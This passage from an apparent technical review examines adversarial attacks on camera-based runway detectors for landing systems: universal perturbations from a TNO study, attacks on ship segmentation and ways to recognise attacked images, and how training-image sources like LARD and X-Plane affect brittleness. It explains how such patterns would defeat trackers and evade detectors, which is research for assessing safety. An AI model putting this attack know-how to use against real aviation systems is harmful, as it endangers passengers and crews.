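An attacker who cannot compute a new perturbation for every frame could prepare one pattern, called a universal perturbation, and add it to all of them. The runway grows in the image during the approach, so the pattern would have to work at many runway sizes.

van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested this at the Dutch research institute TNO with vehicles instead of runways. They trained YOLOv3 on infrared daytime video of military and civilian vehicles driving in circles, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. They then used white-box access to compute one pattern that made the vehicles vanish, with ε = 8/255, using only video taken at 1,500 metres.

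At the seven other distances, the pattern reduced the detector's mAP by 78 to 100 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a median loss above 95 per cent, but the results by distance have a median of 89.9 per cent and a mean of 88.6. The abstract's figure is consistent with a second test, in which van Lier and colleagues computed the pattern from two vehicle types and applied it to seven others.

The most persuasive result is at 1,000 metres, where mAP fell from 0.86 to 0.09. At 4,500 metres the detector's mAP was only 0.10 before the attack, so a loss of 100 per cent means little there. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced mAP by 16 per cent, so the attack depended on the pattern's arrangement as well as its strength. Weaker patterns did less damage. In a separate test, mAP fell from 0.59 to 0.39 when pixel changes were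 limited to four grey levels, and to 0.03 when the limit was eight.

The pattern worked across a range of distances partly because van Lier and colleagues randomly resized the training images to between 75 and 150 per cent of their original size. This makes a vehicle at 1,500 metres look as large as one at 1,000 to 2,000 metres. But the pattern also worked at 2,500 metres and beyond, outside the range that this resizing covered.

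Such a pattern would defeat the tracker in a landing system more easily than separate attacks on single frames. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that misses are independent when they calculated their reassuring figures for losing the runway. A pattern that works at most distances would cause long runs of misses, and at six images a second, ten misses in a row take less than two seconds. A runway's fixed shape would also help the attacker, who would need to cover only a narrow range of views, whereas TNO's vehicles turned through every angle.

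A runway, however, grows much more in apparent size: more than 37 times over LARD's approaches, which run from 3 nautical miles to 0.08, compared with 4.5 times across TNO's distances. TNO's vehicles stayed small, while a runway eventually fills much of the image. TNO's pattern also went straight into the detector, whereas in a system like Daedalean's, a pattern added to the camera image would reach the second network at a different scale in each frame as the crop around the runway grows.

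The attack was less effective in visible light, the usual choice for runway cameras, than in daytime infrared. A pattern computed for a detector trained on visible-light video removed 75 per cent of the mAP for unseen vehicles on average, compared with 97 per cent in daytime infrared. Patterns transferred poorly between the two. The visible-light pattern removed only 7 per cent of the daytime infrared detector's mAP, and the daytime infrared pattern removed 29 per cent of the visible-light detector's. Each kind of video had its own YOLOv3 network, so the change of network may account for much of the poor transfer.

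### Ship masks, and recognising attacked images

The closest aviation study on segmentation masks concerns ships in satellite images. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust of the German Aerospace Center attacked DeepLabV3+, a common convolutional segmentation network, which reached an IoU of 0.90 on clean validation images. They used FGSM with ε = 0.02, or five grey levels, and a five-step PGD with ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels. In one example, FGSM alone made the network miss the ship. They also list noise, blur and inverted colours as black-box attacks, but these are ordinary distortions that involve no search for a harmful pattern.

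Ships, like distant runways, fill little of the image, and both tasks have only one class besides background. But the ships are photographed from directly above on a fairly plain sea, whereas an approach image shows the runway at a shallow angle among roads and fields. The study tests only one architecture, so it cannot show whether another would produce safer masks.

Halmosi and colleagues show more clearly how much making masks robust lowers accuracy on clean images. On one network, training only on images attacked with PGD lowered clean pixel accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent. The gentlest of their ten attacks then reduced accuracy to 78 per cent and the harshest to 47 per cent, so testing with only the gentlest could have made the network look almost immune.

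Bouhlal and Brust's main aim was to recognise attacked images before a system acts on them. They collected three kinds of evidence while the network ran on a small onboard computer. The first was properties of the image, such as its edges, texture, fine detail and how much it changed when saved as a JPEG. The second was the network's output probabilities and computing time, and the third was the computer's temperature, power use and memory use.

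Image features were the most useful for detecting attacks. The network's behaviour helped with some attacks, while the hardware readings were noisy and mostly uninformative. When Bouhlal and Brust ran all the images of one type in a row, the computer warmed up and its memory filled, so temperature alone might have seemed to reveal an attack. To avoid this false result, they alternated between clean images and each type of attack.

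Image features unsurprisingly work at these strengths, because a change of 5 to 25 grey levels adds a lot of fine detail to smooth water. Van Lier and colleagues likewise expect their pattern to show up in an image's fine detail or in a larger compressed file. The faint attacks on runway detectors would be much harder to recognise. If spread evenly, Lébé and colleagues' perturbation would change each value by a seventh of a grey level, less than the rounding error of an 8-bit camera. Bouhlal and Brust also report that earlier methods based on fine detail recognised up to 90 per cent of FGSM, BIM and PGD images but did worse against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which make smaller changes.

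A recogniser in a landing system would also need very few false alarms. At six images a second, a five-minute approach produces 1,800 images, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would interrupt it about 18 times. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these interruptions, and a universal pattern would still trigger the alarms if the recogniser could detect it. But an attacker who knows which features the recogniser uses can include them in the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both networks. SSAH already penalises one kind of visible change in a similar way.

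## Which training images leave a runway detector brittle

A runway detector's robustness depends on its training images as well as its architecture. If those images all come from one renderer, the network may learn that renderer's quirks, such as the texture of its tarmac. It can then fail on images from another source in which a pilot would easily recognize the runway. Several studies have measured this brittleness by changing the source of the test images. None of them attacked the networks, and the detector that performs worst on a new source is not necessarily the easiest to fool with an adversarial perturbation.

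### Google Earth views in the first LARD

Ducoffe and colleagues made the synthetic images with Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any camera position. They first defined an approach cone, the range of positions and orientations an aircraft could plausibly have while landing. They included only clear daylight scenes in which the runway was fully visible and had painted threshold stripes.

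Labelling takes very little manual work. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners once. For each image, software converts these coordinates to the camera's point of view and then projects them onto the picture. If a corner lies a distance Z ahead of the camera and X to one side, then

offset from the image centre = f × X ÷ Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the format of the second LARD, f is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide therefore spans about 7 pixels from 6,000 metres away and 143 pixels from 280 metres.

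The training set has about 451 images per runway but covers only 16 airports. Ducoffe and colleagues avoided making thousands per runway because such similar views could encourage overfitting, where a network learns details of its training images that do not hold elsewhere. They also warn that Google's undisclosed method of combining and adjusting satellite pictures may introduce synthetic biases.

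### Masks from X-Plane

*BARS* labels runways, threshold markings and aiming markings (the pair of broad stripes that show pilots where to touch down) with masks instead of corners. Its 10,256 images, each 1920 by 1080 pixels, show about 40 airports in about 15 countries, from an altitude of 500 metres down to the runway. They include cloudy and night scenes but no fog or haze.

The markings on a given runway always have the same proportions, so software can do much of the labelling. An annotator outlines all three kinds of object in one image. The software warps the outlines into a view from above, where the runway is a rectangle, and records the relative size and position of each marking. In other images of that runway, the annotator outlines only one object, such as the runway itself, and the software calculates the other outlines. A mistake in the first image can therefore affect the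 labels in all the images of that runway.

*BARS* compares eleven segmentation networks on unaltered images. Mask2Former had the highest AP, at 77.4 per cent, followed by DANCE at 72.2, while PolarMask had the lowest, at 31.7. Mask2Former used a large transformer backbone and the others used ResNet-50, so its lead cannot be attributed to its design alone. *BARS* also does not mention keeping the test airports out of the training set, so the training images may have included some of the test runways.

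AP is also a poor measure of how well a detector traces the runway edges that landing software needs. One experiment straightened the masks by fitting four lines to each outline. For the BMask R-CNN network, this reduced a measure of edge roughness by 40 per cent but raised AP by only 0.1 points. An attack that roughened the edges could also leave AP almost unchanged.

### Five renderings of the same approach

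*LARD 2.0*, published in March 2026, uses three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators, listed on deel-ai's project page, *LARD dataset*, as X-Plane 12 and Flight Simulator 2020. A shared file specifies the aircraft's position and orientation for each picture, so every source can render the same view.

The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. The new version covers 260 busy airports with about 980 runways. For each runway, the team chose ten random camera positions in each of three distance bands between 6,000 and 280 metres from the threshold. With five image sources, this would give about 147,000 images, but the team discarded around a quarter, for example because the camera was inside a hill or the markings were missing.

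The same coordinates do not fall on exactly the same spot in every source, because satellite pictures can be misaligned and ground heights differ. An error of 3 metres moves a corner by less than half a pixel from 6,000 metres away, but by more than 9 pixels from 280 metres. The team therefore measured the corners separately in each source:

1. They placed a virtual camera directly above each runway threshold and took a picture.
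2. They checked the pictures by eye and removed runways with missing or unclear markings.
3. A YOLOv11 detector, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, drew a box around the threshold stripes, which gave the two nearby runway corners.
4. Software converted those pixel positions back into ground coordinates.

### Runways at the edge of the approach cone

At a large airport, an aircraft may be on course for one runway while a parallel one is also in view. *LARD 2.0* calls a runway "In ODD" if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed for. A runway is "Extended ODD" if the aircraft is outside the normal limits but within twice those limits.

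Extended runways make ordinary mAP misleading. If the answer key omits them, a detector that finds one gets a false alarm. If the key includes them, a detector that ignores one gets a miss. *LARD 2.0* therefore defines an extended score, e-mAP, that accepts either behaviour:

e-mAP = the highest mAP over all choices of J, with the runways in I and J as the answer key

Here, I is the set of all In ODD runways, and J is any selection of extended runways. The table shows how the ground-truth labels used for scoring affect the results of two YOLOv8 detectors that differ only in which runways they were trained to find. Scores are percentages at an IoU of 0.5.

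| Trained to find | mAP, In ODD only | mAP, both kinds | e-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD runways | 96.7 | 90.8 | 96.5 |
| Both kinds | 87.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |

Either detector can appear six to ten points better than the other under ordinary mAP, but they are almost equal under e-mAP. The first detector found 57 per cent of the extended runways without having been trained to, and the second found 95 per cent.

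The first detector's e-mAP of 96.5 contradicts the definition. J can be empty, so e-mAP can never be lower than the mAP for In ODD runways, which was 96.7. Checking every possible selection from 8,178 extended runways is impossible, so the software presumably used a simpler method, such as adding every extended runway that the detector found.

The metric also has a flaw when used to test attacks. Its choice of J depends on the detections, so an attack that hides an extended runway can remove that runway from the ground truth without lowering the detector's score. A fair test would set the ground truth before the attack.

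### Training on one source and testing on another

*LARD 2.0* measures the effect of the image source by training eleven YOLOv11 detectors with the same settings. Five were trained on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The test images came from all five sources and showed airports that were not in the training set.

The detector trained on all five sources had the best average mAP at an IoU of 0.5. Among the single-source detectors, the one trained on Google Earth did best and the one trained on X-Plane did clearly worst. The results by source follow a pattern:

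- The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others.
- The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors did reasonably well on each other's images but worse on Google Earth and Flight Simulator.
- The Google Earth detector coped better with most other sources than the other single-source detectors did.

*LARD 2.0* suggests that the X-Plane detector overfitted to the simulator's three-dimensional runway models and their textures. This is plausible but untested, since nobody changed only the textures. The explanation for the other results is similar. ArcGIS and Bing Maps drape flat satellite pictures over the ground, while Google Earth adds three-dimensional buildings and so shares features with both virtual globes and simulators.

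The mixed set's advantage comes partly from its size. It contains roughly five times as many images as a single source, and with the same training settings the network probably also received more updates. But the extra images show largely the same views of the same airports, so they mainly add variety in appearance.

The mixed detector was also trained on every source in the test, so its score does not show how it would perform on a new one. The detectors trained on four sources give better evidence of that. Even across sources, their results were closer to the mixed detector's than to the single-source detectors'. The detector trained without Google Earth beat the mixed one on Flight Simulator images, the only such case. However, leaving out one source is a mild test when a similar one remains, as ArcGIS does when Bing Maps is left out.

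### From synthetic images to real landings

All the test images in *LARD 2.0* are synthetic. The first LARD also includes frames from real landing videos, originally 103 and now more than 1,800. *YOLO-RWY* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used these frames to test detectors trained only on LARD's synthetic images. The difficult real images include rain, snow, fog, low light and sun glare. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than AP at 0.5 alone.

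| Detector | Synthetic | Ordinary real | Difficult real |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 75.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 |
| YOLOv8n with varied training images | 74.9 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| YOLO-RWY | 76.0 | 61.1 | 41.3 |
| YOLO-RWY, tested at 1280 pixels | 78.5 | 74.4 | 51.7 |
| YOLO-RWY, trained and tested at 1280 pixels | 84.8 | 75.0 | 48.9 |

YOLO-RWY is a modified YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8. It scored about 15 points lower on ordinary real images than on synthetic ones, and 35 points lower on difficult real images. The second row shows the effect of randomly changing the colours, sharpness, geometry, weather or compression of some training images. This slightly lowered the synthetic score and raised both real ones, which is consistent with the plain detector having overfitted to Google Earth images.

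One alternative design for combining features of different sizes gave the largest gain on synthetic images in its comparison but lowered accuracy on the real ones. A developer with only synthetic test images could therefore choose the wrong detector.

Much of the gap between synthetic and ordinary real images seems to come from image size rather than realism. The first three rows use images reduced to 640 pixels. Testing the same trained network at 1,280 pixels cut the gap from 14.9 points to 4.1. Many of the real images are 3,840 pixels wide and the synthetic ones are 2,448, so reducing both to 640 shrinks the real ones more. The difficult images still scored 27 points below the synthetic ones, so image size explains less of that gap.

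Small errors in the hand-marked labels of the real frames may account for some of the remaining difference, especially for distant runways.

YOLO-RWY's accuracy fell on every test set when the team fine-tuned it on more synthetic images of the same kind, taken from LARD but held back from training. Adding ordinary real images in a further round of fine-tuning raised its score on difficult real images from 41.3 to as much as 58.2 per cent.

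### Simulator images and night landings

X-Plane images can be more useful than the cross-source results suggest. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, a team from Airbus and the University of Toulouse trained Faster R-CNN on 1,000 real images from 19 airports, on 10,000 X-Plane 12 images from 199 airports, or on both. They tested each version on 200 real daytime images from eight other airports. In a second round, they replaced half of the daytime X-Plane images with night scenes and added a test on 200 real night images. The table gives AP in per cent, averaged over the same IoU thresholds as before.

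| Training images | Day | Day, after adding simulated night | Night, after adding simulated night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| X-Plane only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers at each step | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Equal numbers, with feature matching | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The real-only detector trained on no night images, so its scores come from the same network in both rounds. Feature matching adds a penalty to the training loss when the network represents real and simulated runways differently. It gave the best scores in the second round, but its lead over random mixing was less than a point, too little to mean much with 200 test images.

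Training on X-Plane images alone worked as well as training on real images by day. This comparison favored X-Plane, though, because the real training set had a tenth as many images and many were near-duplicates. The team also suggest that the network's earlier training on COCO photographs helped, because it had already learned features of real images from them.

This study and *LARD 2.0* used different detectors, training procedures and test images, which may explain why their results differ. The simulator's version does not explain it, since both used X-Plane 12. A detector that fails on a flat satellite picture may still work on a photograph, because neither photographs nor X-Plane show the world as a picture draped over the ground, so performance on other renderers is an imperfect substitute for a test on real images.

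On night images, the networks trained with simulated night scenes scored nearly three times as high as the one trained only on real daytime images. The study does not report night scores for networks trained on simulated daytime images alone, so some of the gain may come from training on more airports rather than on night scenes.

### A new airport in the same simulator

A detector can also fail when the renderer stays the same. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues at Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden trained Faster R-CNN on 8,000 X-Plane images of approaches to Lisbon (*Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, 2021). They took the camera positions from the signals that real airliners broadcast. Every training image showed the view from a level aircraft at two in the afternoon under a clear sky.

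Lindén and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Varying the time of day, the clouds or the aircraft's pitch, roll or yaw reduced AP moderately. Clouds and time of day mattered more for distant runways, and the aircraft's orientation mattered more for close ones. Changing the airport to Paris-Orly reduced AP sharply, and at Hamad International Airport in Qatar AP fell to a fraction of its Lisbon value. They conclude that airport location is the most important factor to vary.

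The ranking depends on how far each factor was varied. Roll was limited to 7 degrees either way, and the images included no night or fog. A network that has seen only one airport is also bound to learn some of that airport's surroundings. But the result is a good reason to use different airports for training and testing, as *LARD 2.0* does.

The researchers also tested on real images, using ten videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta. In each rotation, they trained on seven videos, chose settings with two and tested on one. Pre-training on simulator images raised the average AP from 78.5 to 79.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The simulator images had little to add because the detector had already seen the test runway in the other videos. Lindén and colleagues expect a larger benefit at an unfamiliar runway.

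### Would the same detector be easier to attack?

Reliance on texture could make a detector vulnerable both to a new source and to an attack. Suppose that two detectors each gain 2.0 points of confidence logit from the same 1,000 pixels. One uses a faint texture that differs from plain tarmac by 2 grey levels at each pixel. The other uses the contrast between the runway and the grass, which is 60 levels. If both respond linearly, each pixel must contribute

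texture: 2.0 ÷ (1,000 × 2) = 0.001 per grey level

contrast: 2.0 ÷ (1,000 × 60) ≈ 0.000033 per grey level

An attack that shifts every pixel by one level, in whichever direction lowers the logit, reduces the first detector's logit by 1.0 and the second's by only 0.033. Changing the renderer would also remove the texture but keep most of the contrast. By this argument, the X-Plane detector should be unusually easy to attack.

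A new image source changes far more than texture. Differences in colour, lighting and building shape can change pixel values by dozens of grey levels, more than a small perturbation limit ε allows. A detector might fail on Bing Maps images because the grass is a different green from that in its training images, and still resist faint adversarial perturbations.

A detector that handles images from many sources can still be vulnerable to attack. Lébé and colleagues used a white-box attack to reduce the mAP of SSD and FCOS detectors almost to zero, even though the detectors had been trained on roughly the whole training half of *LARD 2.0*, which probably included all five sources. Varied training images may make a detector less dependent on any one texture but leave the many small sensitivities that an attack combines. Random changes to training images have the same limitation. *YOLO-RWY* lists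 resistance to attacks among the requirements for a landing system and presents its random image changes as a way to improve safety, but does not test its detector against any attack.

The Lancaster results also leave open which training images make a runway detector brittle, because the defended network made larger errors on real images than on synthetic ones even without an attack. A mixed public training set could make a detector more vulnerable to transferred attacks, since attacks on ship detectors did more damage when the substitute and target models shared training data.

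### A test of the link

The eleven YOLOv11 detectors from *LARD 2.0* would allow a direct test. A researcher could attack the X-Plane detector and the mixed-source detector on the same X-Plane test images, compare the results, and repeat this for the other four sources. Each single-source detector must be tested on images from its own source, because an attack shows little on images where the detector already fails.

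The test would need the following steps:

1. Select about 1,000 images from each source on which both detectors place the box correctly.
2. Run PGD separately on each detector, with the same ε, number of steps and random restarts. Use one loss that hides the runway and another that moves its box.
3. Repeat the attack at several values of ε, including whole grey levels that would survive rounding to 8 bits.
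4. Add random noise of the same size as a control.
5. Record how many runways disappear and how far the remaining boxes move, using an answer key fixed before the attack.

The smaller values of ε matter because a strong attack might defeat every detector and hide the differences between them. With 1,000 images and a success rate near one half, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so a difference of 10 points would be clear.

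Testing the published detectors would not separate the effect of image variety from that of image quantity. That would require training a new mixed detector on as many images as a single-source one, with a fifth from each source, and repeating the training several times to measure random variation. Training a detector on X-Plane runways re-rendered with varied tarmac textures, but the same shapes and lighting, would then test the texture explanation. If the new textures made the detector better on other sources but no harder to attack, its poor performance on other sources and its vulnerability to attack would have different causes.
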